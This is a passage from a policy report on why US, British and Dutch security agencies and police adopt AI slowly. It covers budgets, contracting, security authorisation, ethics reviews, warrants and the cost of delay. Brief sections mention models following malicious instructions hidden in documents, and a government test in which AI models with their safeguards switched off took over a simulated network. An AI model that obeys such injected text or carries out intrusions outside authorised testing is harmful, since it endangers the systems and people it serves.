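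The agency can then ask companies for offers. *Defense Contracts* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, measured the time from that request to a signed contract. For Pentagon purchases worth between $250,000 and $50 million, the median fell from 36 days in fiscal 2019 to 29 in fiscal 2022. For larger purchases, it rose from 185 days to 255. Buying a new AI tool probably takes longer than these medians, because they leave out the planning before the request and include simple orders under existing contracts.

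Before anyone can use the tool, it needs an authorization to operate (ATO), in which a senior official accepts the security risk of running it. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) estimates that getting an ATO takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He gives no source for the figure, but he is a Navy engineering officer, so it is probably a fair insider's estimate.

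| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the budget request | 12 months |
| Waiting for Congress to provide the money | 8 months, or 13 if Congress is five months late |
| Getting offers and signing a contract | 1 month, or 8 for $50 million or more |
| Authorization to operate | 3 to 6 months |
| Total | 24 to 39 months |

The total is a rough sum of figures from different sources. Some steps can overlap, because officials can draft the request for offers, and sometimes start the security checks, before the money arrives. An agency that already has suitable money could skip the first 20 months or more and have the tool in four to 14 months. For an analyst, whether the agency has spare money matters far more than how fast its contract office works.

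AI companies move much faster. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, then versions 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5 by the end of September 2025, which is a new version about every four and a half months. At that pace, between five and nine versions would come out while the analyst waited. This would matter a great deal if the contract named a particular version, but much less if it covered a service that always used a current one.

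The agency also has to decide whether to repeat its security check each time the model changes. If it repeats a three-month check for every new version, its staff will have the latest model about a third of the time. If the check takes six months, they will never have it. Either check would be too slow to meet the Department of War's order that new models reach the forces within 30 days. The agency could instead authorize the platform and let models change inside it, as Courtney suggests for GenAI.mil.

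Approval in one place often does not count in another. The Army must assess a tool separately for its office network and for equipment in the field. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

### What the rules are for

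Congress uses budget categories to check that the Pentagon spends money as approved. The main ones are research and development, procurement, and operation and maintenance. The commission pointed out that these categories follow the stages of industrial production. An army designs a tank, buys a thousand and then keeps them running for decades, but a software team may design, release and repair its product in the same week. If the analyst's agency has only maintenance money, it can probably pay to fix a fault in the tool but may not be able to add Arabic, because that could count as development.

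Most operating money also expires after a year. The commission's interim report, quoted in The Cipher Brief, describes a year-end rush to spend what is left, sometimes on low priorities. Expiring money is harder to manage when AI services charge by use, because nobody can predict how many questions analysts will ask. The commission proposed letting the Pentagon carry 5 percent of its operating money into a second year.

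The contracting rules are meant to protect taxpayers, according to an earlier GAO report. They also support competition, small businesses and openness. To compare bids fairly, an agency usually specifies in detail what it wants before it sees any offers. This works less well for a language model than for boots, because staff often learn what a model is good for only by trying it.

For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed people who run AI firms. He found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer but disliked its contracts. They wanted contracts awarded quickly, with terms they could negotiate and change as the work went on. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, so their answers are better evidence of what deters them than of which rules the public doesn't need.

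The security checks have the strongest justification, because a flaw in a chatbot on a secret network could expose the names of informants. But they don't fit AI very well either. Courtney warns that the Pentagon tests an AI system's performance and its resistance to attack in separate processes. A model could therefore pass its performance tests and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document. An agency can spend six months on approval without testing for this kind of attack, which is the most likely one.

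### The valley of death

Defence writers call the gap between funding for a prototype and funding for full use the "valley of death". The two usually come from different parts of the budget. Suppose a small company finishes a successful trial in March 2026. It has just missed the February deadline, so the next budget that could include its product won't provide money until October 2028. The company has to pay its engineers for 31 months while it waits.

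Some agencies struggle to pay even for the trial. FBI staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that, without a research budget, they found it hard to justify spending on unproven tools when operations needed the money. They had asked the Director of National Intelligence's office for funds but could not count on getting them. The 2022 law that ordered the audits also set up a pilot scheme to help move new technology into regular use. The FBI submitted a list of projects, but the Director's office chose none of them.

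The two smaller offices also struggled to get money for AI. The DEA's intelligence office had looked for tools to automate reading investigative reports, but the DEA preferred to spend on systems the whole agency could use. The Treasury's intelligence office asked for money to explore AI in fiscal 2025, but the department left it out of its budget request, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General. An office that misses one budget normally has to wait a year for the next.

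These are officials' own explanations, and officials are unlikely to tell an auditor that they have enough money. Government Executive's *Workforce shortages, security fears among biggest hindrances to agency AI adoption* reports a survey in which federal staff named tight budgets as the main obstacle to buying new technology. Their answers have the same weakness, and Google, which sells AI to the government, commissioned the survey.

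The gap between a successful trial and full use is less of a problem for general chatbots than for specialised tools. Google and OpenAI have plenty of other customers and will improve their models whether or not the FBI buys them. A start-up whose software identifies drug-smuggling boats may have only two or three possible buyers, all of them slow. Agencies are also right to drop some prototypes. If an agency paid to put every successful trial into full use, it would buy many tools that worked only for a small group of enthusiasts.

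### Other transactions

American agencies can legally bypass the ordinary procurement rules by using other transaction authority (OTA). It lets an agency and a company negotiate their own terms for research or a prototype and change the work as they learn. In defence, a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a second competition, provided that companies competed for the original agreement. The agency still has to find the money for production.

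The intelligence agencies have been slow to take up this faster route. In December 2022, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to pass the power to use it down to them, and the Director's office did so in February 2024. The DEA named an official to use it that November, as a result of the audit. The FBI had only a draft policy at that point and planned to finish it by the end of September 2025, 33 months after Congress's instruction.

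Officials at the Treasury's intelligence office told auditors that their new authority had solved the problem. The auditors disagreed, because the Treasury had not drafted its internal rules for such agreements, and by December 2024 the office had still not formally put anyone in charge of them. The office also needed staff who knew enough about AI to write and manage the agreements.

The Pentagon has much more experience with this kind of buying. In June 2025 it signed an other transaction agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and the next month it announced deals of the same size with Google, Anthropic and xAI. Its GenAI.mil service opened that December with Google's Gemini. If that is a fair measure, a large department can go from a deal to a working service in about five months when it has the money and its leaders want it quickly, though few tools have a cabinet secretary's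 backing.

Freedom from rules about open competition and pricing makes it harder for outsiders to see what an agency bought and whether it paid too much. Courtney cites a warning from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, that wider exemptions for commercial products "may reduce transparency and weaken DoD oversight".

### Software with AI hidden inside

FBI staff told the auditors that they could rule out undisclosed AI in a product only if the supplier provided a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Few suppliers provide one. A 2021 presidential order called for guidance requiring suppliers to provide these lists, but the official guidance still described the practice as new.

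The list would not be enough for AI anyway. It might show that a records system includes a certain language model, but not what data the model learned from or how often it makes mistakes. Suppliers also do not have to get independent tests of accuracy, which worried one FBI official. The bureau runs its own tests of some face-recognition software with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, but it could hardly do that for every office program.

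Courtney proposes a fuller "AI bill of materials" to accompany each model. Among other things, it would record the training data, any models from other companies, the results of simulated attacks and the government's legal rights to use each part. Those rights matter because some free models have licences that forbid commercial use, and suppliers may also limit what customers do with a model, as Anthropic did with Claude. Congress has said the Pentagon should apply its rules on software lists to AI where it can.

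When an agency can't see the AI inside a product, it may adopt AI too slowly or too quickly. A careful agency may spend months testing the product or decide not to buy it. A less careful one may adopt AI by accident when a supplier adds automatic summaries to a case-management system that the agency approved two years earlier.

### What the Air Force learned from open calls

Most claims about procurement reform rest on interviews and anecdotes. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it can separate the effect of a buying method from the quality of the companies that use it.

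The US Air Force gives research awards to small businesses. It traditionally asked for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open calls, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Evaluators scored both kinds of proposal the same way, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out.

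Companies just above the cut-off should be very similar to those just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study 2,283 companies that entered between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. They followed the companies until early 2023.

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, a large effect given that only about one in six applicants got one. Winning also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Narrowly specified awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth $150,000 each and open awards only about $50,000. There was weak evidence that winning a narrowly specified award made a company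 more likely to win further small research awards, but the Air Force did not want companies that depended on those.

The open format itself seems to have helped, beyond any effect of attracting better start-ups, probably because companies knew of uses for their technology that the Air Force had not thought of. Open calls did attract younger companies and more from places like Silicon Valley. But among 507 companies that had entered a narrow competition before trying an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the traditional programme, awards on less specific topics also led to more patents than awards on very specific ones.

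Howell and colleagues warn that the 11.4-point estimate has a wide range of uncertainty. They also tracked companies rather than technologies, so a company might have won an award for one product and later sold the military another. They treat a later contract as a sign of adoption, but a contract does not show that anyone regularly uses the product. The study covers all kinds of technology, mostly from before language models spread, and does not measure whether open calls were faster. One of the four authors worked for the Air Force.

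The study is still good evidence that describing a product too narrowly can shut out useful ones. It gives more reason to change what agencies ask for than to drop competition, since companies competed in both programmes. Congress took up the idea before the study came out, and in 2022 it required every part of the Pentagon with such a programme to hold at least one open call a year. An intelligence office might find this difficult because it would have to judge proposals for products it hadn't asked for, and the Treasury's office already lacked people who could evaluate AI.

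### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to favour commercial products and other transaction agreements. The January 2026 orders went further. The AI strategy makes the ability to deliver new models within 30 days of release a main criterion for choosing suppliers, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive rules that are not set by law.

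The reforms deal mostly with the shorter delays. If the Pentagon eliminated the one month of contracting for the analyst's tool, the quickest route would still take 23 months. Cutting the authorization to 30 days would save another two months, or five where it now takes six. The rest of the wait is for the budget, and the Pentagon cannot shorten Congress's part of that by itself.

One of the January orders requires the officials in charge of groups of related programmes to each set aside money for quick upgrades, such as new software, starting with the fiscal 2028 budget. That could help some products cross the valley of death, because funding would be ready when a trial succeeded. The money will not be available before October 2027. The commission also wanted Congress to allow some new programmes to start under a continuing resolution, which could save the analyst up to five months in a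 bad year.

In the defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered a security policy for AI and a team to set common standards for testing models, with a framework due by June 2027. These requirements could slow purchases at first, since suppliers will have more to prove, but could speed them up later if the Navy starts to accept the Air Force's test results.

There is little evidence yet on whether any of this works. GAO's data on contract times end in 2022, and GAO found that Pentagon officials did not regularly monitor those times across the department. A tracker for purchases above $250 million had gaps in its data. The January strategy calls for monthly figures on how fast its main AI projects deploy their tools. Publishing those figures would help, but the department would also need to report how many of the tools staff still used a year later.

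### How local police buy

Local police departments can often skip most of these steps. A chief may be able to sign for a small purchase without a council vote, or order from a contract that another public body has already negotiated. No senior official has to accept the security risk in writing. A department could have officers using a product within a week of seeing it demonstrated.

Police can get software even faster when it is free. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs from the internet, offered free trials directly to officers. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at about 1,800 public agencies had used or tried the product before March 2020, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. The New Orleans police used Palantir's data-analysis software for about six years from 2012. Palantir provided it free, so the city never put it through ordinary public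 purchasing. The Verge reported in 2018 that leading members of the city council had not known about it.

Some suppliers sell AI as part of a larger package. In 2017, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, offered American police departments free cameras for a year. It now sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from body camera audio. A department that already has Axon's cameras can add Draft One without looking for a new supplier, which is convenient but also means that nobody has to compare it with rival tools.

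Grants can create a funding gap after a purchase rather than before it. Suppose a department wins $100,000 for number-plate readers, enough to buy them and run them for two years. It has to spend the money by a deadline, so it picks a product that is ready to install. In the third year it must find $30,000 for the subscription or switch the readers off.

A free trial lets a small department find out whether a tool works before paying for it, which the FBI found hard to do. But the department has to decide in advance what would count as success, as the San Diego County Sheriff's Office does by writing performance targets into its contracts. Otherwise it may keep the tool only because officers are used to it.

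Quick purchases can also slow a department down later. After five years, its video, reports and training may all depend on one company's system. If a competitor then releases a much better tool, switching to it could take longer than the original purchase did.

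## Do civil-liberty safeguards cause the delay?

An agency that has funding and a contract for an AI tool may still need an ethics review, a warrant or a new law before using it. Amy Zegart and others suggest that such safeguards put democracies at a disadvantage. Audits and official reviews in three countries provide evidence of how long some of these safeguards took, and why.

### The FBI's AI Ethics Council

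An FBI team that wants to use an AI tool submits a form to the bureau's AI Ethics Council describing the tool's purpose, benefits, risks and effects on privacy. The team then meets with the council, which decides by majority vote. If the team can't satisfy the requirements, it has to revise its plan or retire the tool.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the council approved 20 use cases between January 2022 and July 2024, taking an average of 40 days each. Another 17 were still pending in July 2024. They had waited 173 days on average, and one had waited 302 days. Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* described the backlog as a sign of "systemic inefficiencies".

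The auditors blamed the changing rules. In 2024 the FBI stopped all but urgent reviews because the Office of Management and Budget had issued new requirements for AI across the government, and the White House was preparing a memorandum on AI in national security, which came out that October. The FBI also decided to review AI on its national security systems, which had been exempt. By July the council had approved only one use case that year. The 173 days therefore mostly reflect unsettled rules, and the 40 days are a better measure of the delay an ethics review causes when the rules stay the same.

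The 173 days are also only the time waited so far. If none of the 17 cases was urgent and reviews restarted in January 2025 as planned, the average wait would have reached about 11 months before the council considered them. The 40-day figure may make the council look slightly faster than it is, because it covers only finished cases, and easy cases finish first. The pause can't explain the whole backlog either. One team's case had waited 302 days by July 2024, so the team must have submitted it by about October 2023, some three months before the year of the pause began.

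Still, 40 days is short compared with the two years or more that budgeting, buying and authorisation can take. The review need not add even 40 days, because under FBI policy a use case goes to the council when it moves from research to planning, so the council can review it while the team waits for money.

The rules changed again just as reviews were due to resume. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the new requirements, and the Office of Management and Budget replaced them that April. The council was evidently working by June, when Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities* described it as scrutinising every AI tool the FBI deployed. The FBI had 139 approved use cases by August 2026. If these went through the same kind of approval as the audit's 20, the bureau approved about 119 in two years, compared with 20 in the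 two and a half years before. The outcome of the 17 waiting cases does not appear to be public.

Required risk checks did not delay nine of the FBI's AI tools. In January 2026 the bureau disclosed that it was already using the tools, which were "high-impact", the government's label for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. FedScoop reported that the FBI had not completed the checks for any of them, and the Justice Department missed the April deadline for doing so. When the bureau's chief AI officer spoke about obstacles that August, she said the technology's price was "a little steep".

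### Bulk datasets in Britain

British intelligence agencies have a stronger complaint. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ keep bulk personal datasets, such as travel records, that mostly cover people of no interest to them. They search the datasets for suspects and use some to train AI models. Since 2018 they have needed a warrant to keep and examine such data. A minister must authorise the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it.

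In 2023 the government asked David Anderson, a barrister who used to review Britain's terrorism laws, whether these rules were too strict. His *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) found that MI5 had taken a median of more than three months from identifying the data to getting a new warrant. But adding a dataset to an existing warrant for a whole class of data could be quite quick.

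Most of the work came before and after the judges' approval. Staff had to check each dataset, often by hand, for health records and other protected information, which is very hard when the data consists of billions of web pages. They usually had to build special systems to examine the data, and they had to justify each use in writing, often in nearly identical words. The agencies called the approval system itself "reasonably efficient", and Anderson considered it the least problematic of the five issues they raised.

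Anderson heard several examples of the harm this did. Intelligence officers overseas sometimes shared a room with military colleagues who had lawfully acquired a dataset, but the officers could not move it to their own terminals without a warrant, or ask those colleagues to search it for them. Data scientists spent months getting warrants for standard training data that any company could download. In some operations, approval came too late for the dataset to be used. Anderson saw classified evidence and questioned the teams involved, so his findings are more credible than an agency's own complaints. However, outsiders cannot judge how serious the losses were.

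The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International told him that the existing safeguards were "minimal" and should be stronger. Privacy International argued that no change in technology since 2016 had stopped the law from working as intended.

MI5 hoped to halve its three-month delay by simplifying its administration, with no change in the law. If that was realistic, about half of the delay came from how MI5 had chosen to follow the rules.

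Anderson nevertheless supported lighter rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers and company registers. Parliament introduced them in April 2024. They affect a small share of the agencies' data. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20 percent of their datasets would qualify, and GCHQ estimated nearer 8 percent. The agencies had first proposed to decide for themselves which datasets qualified, but Anderson wanted judicial commissioners to oversee those decisions, as he told the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL] Debate* (2023). Keeping the judges involved probably added little delay, because their review was the quick part of the process.

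The new law also extended ordinary warrants for bulk datasets from six months to 12, a change the government outlined in Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2023). No minister or judge had ever refused to renew one. Renewals had therefore taken up staff time without forcing an agency to give up a dataset, although having to apply may have encouraged agencies to drop data they no longer needed. Anderson's figures predate the law, so they cannot show how much time it has saved.

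A comparison with the United States suggests that there are limits to how much time looser safeguards would save. Anderson noted that American military intelligence agencies can use publicly available information without outside review. People still accuse these agencies of adopting AI too slowly.

### The Dutch temporary law

Since May 2018 the two Dutch intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD, have needed approval from an independent body, the TIB, for intrusive methods such as hacking and phone tapping. The TIB, which has one technical expert and two members with long experience as judges or in the courts, checks each request after a minister has agreed to it. The law that introduced this requirement also made the services delete irrelevant data.

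The Netherlands Court of Audit's *The law forces, time presses, practice compels* (2021) concluded that applications took longer than under the previous law and left less time for investigations. The full Dutch text, Algemene Rekenkamer's *De wet dwingt, de tijd dringt, de praktijk wringt* (2021), estimated that the extra requirements permanently take up 9 percent of the AIVD's staff capacity and 10 percent of the MIVD's. The services reconstructed these estimates at the auditors' request because neither had measured its workload before the law changed.

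The auditors blamed other causes as well as the safeguards. Politicians had prepared the law in a hurry, ministers had underestimated and underfunded the work of carrying it out, and the services had IT backlogs, partly because of earlier budget cuts. The auditors thought none of these causes dominated. The services each received €5 million to implement the law but spent it on other things, partly because the money came late in the year.

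According to about:intel's *The Dutch Temporary Cyber Act*, the Dutch intelligence services argued that the oversight system made them too slow to investigate foreign hackers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 therefore replaced some of the TIB's advance checks with supervision by a second watchdog, the CTIVD, during and after an operation. The law applies mainly to investigations of countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands, especially Russia and China.

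So far the temporary law has been a poor test of whether lighter safeguards make the services faster. In berthub.eu's *On the new Dutch Intelligence and Security Law*, Bert Hubert, a former AIVD officer and supervisor, complained just before the law took effect that the government had not hired or housed the ten extra overseers it had promised. Because the CTIVD lacked suitable premises, it could not fully supervise the law's use until October 2025, and the TIB would not assess requests that the CTIVD could not supervise. In 2025 the services used the temporary law in 70 of their 4,615 requests, or 1.5 percent.

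The services did not use the part of the law closest to AI, which covers automated analysis of data they intercept in bulk. They and their watchdogs disagreed about how to apply it, according to the ministers' letter to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025).

The TIB's annual report for 2025 suggests that advance approval is not a major cause of delay. The TIB dealt with about 96 percent of requests within a week of the minister's permission. It found 4.5 percent unlawful, but approved nearly 70 percent of those after the services changed them, leaving 1.3 percent never approved. In an emergency, the services can start at once with a minister's spoken permission, and the TIB checks afterwards. They did this in only 2.9 percent of cases, down from 5.7 percent in 2023. None of these figures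 includes the time staff spend preparing a request, which was the auditors' concern.

The temporary law even slowed some decisions. It let ministers appeal against the TIB's rulings, so the TIB began to write longer ones that would stand up in court. A few took more than four weeks.

The ministers wrote that the parts of the law in use had made the services faster, although they could not say whether the law had met its aim. Their evidence was interviews inside the two services. TIB (2025) told parliament that hacking operations under the law had not produced the significant extra results the services had hoped for. The TIB has an interest in defending its own role, and it also said it was too early to judge the law fully. Members of D66, a liberal party, asked in the Tweede Kamer what the ministers' optimism was based on.

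Without waiting for a clearer answer, the Dutch cabinet published a draft law in August 2026 that would let the services pursue, without advance approval, anyone thought to be working for a designated foreign adversary. The defence minister, Dilan Yesilgöz, argued that by the time the services have permission to follow a hacker online, "they have already gone", according to DutchNews' *Dutch spy agencies to get more powers against foreign enemies* (2026). A week's wait could well be too long if a hacker changes servers every day, but the emergency procedure already exists for such cases. The draft would also let AI search a bulk dataset before anyone had decided whether staff could look at it, according to DutchNews' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026).

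### Rules that forbid a use

A 40-day review delays the use of a tool, while a ban prevents its use until the ban ends. If a city's police do not use face recognition because elected councillors have banned it, they are obeying the law rather than being slow to adopt the technology. Many laws combine bans with conditions.

| Law or ruling | What it forbids | What it allows after an extra step |
|---|---|---|
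| San Francisco ordinance, 2019 | Face recognition by city police | Other new surveillance tools, once the city's supervisors approve a policy |
| EU AI Act, bans in force since February 2025 | Building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately; predicting that someone will offend from a profile alone | Live face recognition in public for a few serious purposes, with approval from a judge or independent authority |
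| German Federal Constitutional Court, 2023 | Far-reaching analysis of police data under vague laws | The same analysis, once a law defines how serious the threat must be |

American bans on police face recognition have often been short. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and in July 2022 allowed it again for violent crimes. Virginia's ban on its use by local police lasted one year. In hindsight, both bans only delayed police use of the technology.

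Some police also got round the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's officers had done so at least five times and got no matches, so in those cases the ban probably made little difference.

The EU AI Act does not apply to national security work, so it explains little of the delay at Europe's intelligence services. For police, its approval rule for live face recognition adds little time in an emergency, because officers can start scanning and ask for approval within 24 hours. But a country must first pass its own law allowing it, which could take years. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which include many police tools, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A force choosing software that winter could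 not be sure which rules it would have to meet, a problem the FBI's council also faced in 2024.

The German court's ruling concerned Palantir's data-analysis software, which police in the state of Hesse had used since 2017 to link records from different databases. In February 2023 the court found the state's law unconstitutional because it let police analyse data in too many situations. The court gave Hesse until the end of September to write a new law and let officers keep using the software under tighter limits in the meantime. Hesse met the deadline. The ruling restricted how police could use software they had already adopted, but did not interrupt its use.

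Police in Baden-Württemberg had to wait eight months for a law that let them use Palantir's software. They signed the contract in March 2025, and the state parliament passed the law that November. The government could have avoided most of the delay by settling the law before it bought the software.

### Do clear rules speed adoption?

Some people argue that clear safeguards make adoption faster. Suppose a detective wants a chatbot to summarise witness interviews. If her force has a rule that allows this as long as an officer checks each summary against the recording, she can start today. Without a rule, she has to ask her manager, who asks a lawyer. The lawyer has no precedent and will get the blame if something goes wrong, so the safest answer is no. A clear rule also protects the manager who says yes, and it means suppliers know what they have to build.

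The FBI's pause supports this argument, since the council approved use cases in 40 days when the rules were settled and almost stopped approving them when the rules changed. The DEA also held back parts of its own AI guidelines because it was waiting for the White House memorandum. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD complained that vaguely worded standards on bulk data led to endless discussions with its supervisors, according to Computable's *Gebruik bulkdata lijdensweg voor AIVD* (2021). The later dispute over automated analysis had a similar effect.

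The warrant rules for bulk datasets do not apply to British counter-terrorism police, yet the police told Anderson that they wanted a dedicated legal mechanism for keeping and examining such data. They presumably expected a firm legal basis to be worth the extra paperwork.

British use of live face recognition followed a similar course. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The College of Policing published national guidance in 2022, and police then used the technology far more than they had before the ruling. But the software had also improved, and ministers were encouraging forces to use it, so the guidance may not have caused much of the increase.

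MI5's experience counts against the argument, because it shows that clear rules can still be slow if they don't suit the data. Its warrant rules came with a 74-page code of practice, and Anderson thought they were logical enough on paper, but they proved cumbersome because they treated a public encyclopaedia much like a stolen file.

Most of this evidence shows that agencies slow down when rules are vague or changing. It supports the claim that an agency that has to follow rules will adopt AI faster if they are settled and specific, but it does not show that agencies with clear rules adopt AI faster than agencies with none. An American police department with no AI policy can take up a free trial within a week, and even a well-written policy would not speed that up.

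### Safeguards against money, staff and data

For American federal agencies, safeguards are a smaller cause of delay than money, staff or data. The wait for a budget alone is many times longer than a working ethics review at the FBI. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General treated funding and hiring as the main administrative barriers, and it added changing policy to the list itself, because staff had not directly named it. (Staff may have been reluctant to criticise ethics rules in front of an inspector general, so their silence is weaker evidence than the 40 days.)

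Safeguards matter more to British and Dutch intelligence services, whose work depends on bulk data. There they may well cause as much delay as staff shortages, and the two causes are hard to separate. When new legal duties take up 9 percent of the AIVD's capacity, the safeguard creates a staffing problem. Underfunding can also slow a safeguard down. At the end of 2025 the TIB had 17 staff to help it assess nearly 100 requests a week, on a yearly budget of €2.15 million. Extra lawyers and technicians there might save the services more time than a new law would, and would cost little compared with intelligence budgets.

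Local American police face few legal checks on their use of most AI tools, so safeguards can explain little of any delay. The exception is face recognition, which some cities ban. Where a city enforces its ban, the ban alone keeps police from using the technology, and more money, staff or better data would not change that.

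## What does slow adoption cost?

People who want security agencies to adopt AI faster argue mainly that time is short. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In November Richard Horne, who runs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their networks, predicted an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said AI lets attackers find and exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations have tolerated for years.

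If they are right, an agency cannot wait for proof of damage before it acts. An American agency that starts the ordinary budget process when it notices the damage will get its tool two or three years later. But the argument also assumes AI would have prevented the damage, which is easier to show for some kinds of work than for others.

### Software flaws

An attacker needs one flaw that the defender has not fixed. AI helps both find flaws faster, so it matters who searches first.

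The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has shown how cheap the search has become. It gave three OpenAI models a foothold next to Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had designed to be secure, with no planted way in. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network had done so only eight months earlier (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

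The test favored the models in several ways. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and 15 hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice one. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows security feature. A faulty router setting also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so the result does not show how often the models would break into a real company or ministry.

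For $168, an agency could run the same search on its own network, and it could repeat the search every month. It would have a full plan of the network and no need to hide. An agency that leaves the search to its adversary is taking a large risk, since running it would cost so little.

Some defenders got a head start of this kind in April 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave it to more than 40 organisations to test their own defences. In earlier tests, Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, The Next Web (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure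 Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power plants defend themselves, did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). There is no public evidence that CISA's wait led to a break-in.

Researchers call this policy of giving defenders a head start "differential access". Under the version they proposed in 2025, a developer would promote weaker models to everyone, give vetted defenders controlled access to stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous to a very small group. The developer would choose defenders based on their importance and their ability to use the model safely. Withholding a model from everyone also has risks, because attackers may steal it, build their own or wait for a free model to catch up, while defenders learn nothing. If the developer gives only a few defenders access, the rest stay exposed, though many small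 organisations could not use early access anyway because they have nobody to act on what the model finds.

### Senator Warner's account

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command.

Warner made the remark on 11 June 2026 at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, who came from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute. None of them worked for the NSA, and Warner was repeating something he had heard in private. The hearing is therefore weak evidence of what Mythos did, although it is good evidence that Warner made the remark.

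An unnamed US official later gave a more modest account, saying that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had found certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment. Social media posts presented Warner's remark as news of a real attack on the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, who had quoted Warner, said people had taken the line out of context, IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported. The test was an authorised exercise in which the government attacked its own networks to find their weaknesses.

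The two accounts disagree about what was achieved in hours: finding a flaw, exploiting it or taking over a whole network. Both describe a defender finding the flaws first. If the agencies then fixed what Mythos found, this is the best example so far of early adoption helping, but SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* points out that the NSA has not said what the tests found.

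The day after the hearing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including many defenders. A group of trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). More than 100 security specialists protested that it was dangerous to remove good defensive tools without a good reason, but they also wrote that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the two weeks without Mythos probably did defenders little harm, because they could use other tools.

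### Attacks since the summer

By September, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, mostly by people who had combined cheap models with software meant for testing defences. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change.

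So far, the harm has come more from old weaknesses that nobody fixed than from new ones that AI discovered. Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The attacker finds it in ten days. The defender finds it in five but takes another 30 to install the fix, and so is exposed for 25 days. If AI cut the defender's search to half a day, the exposure would fall only to 20.5 days. If the defender still searched for five days without AI but installed the fix in five, there would be no exposure.

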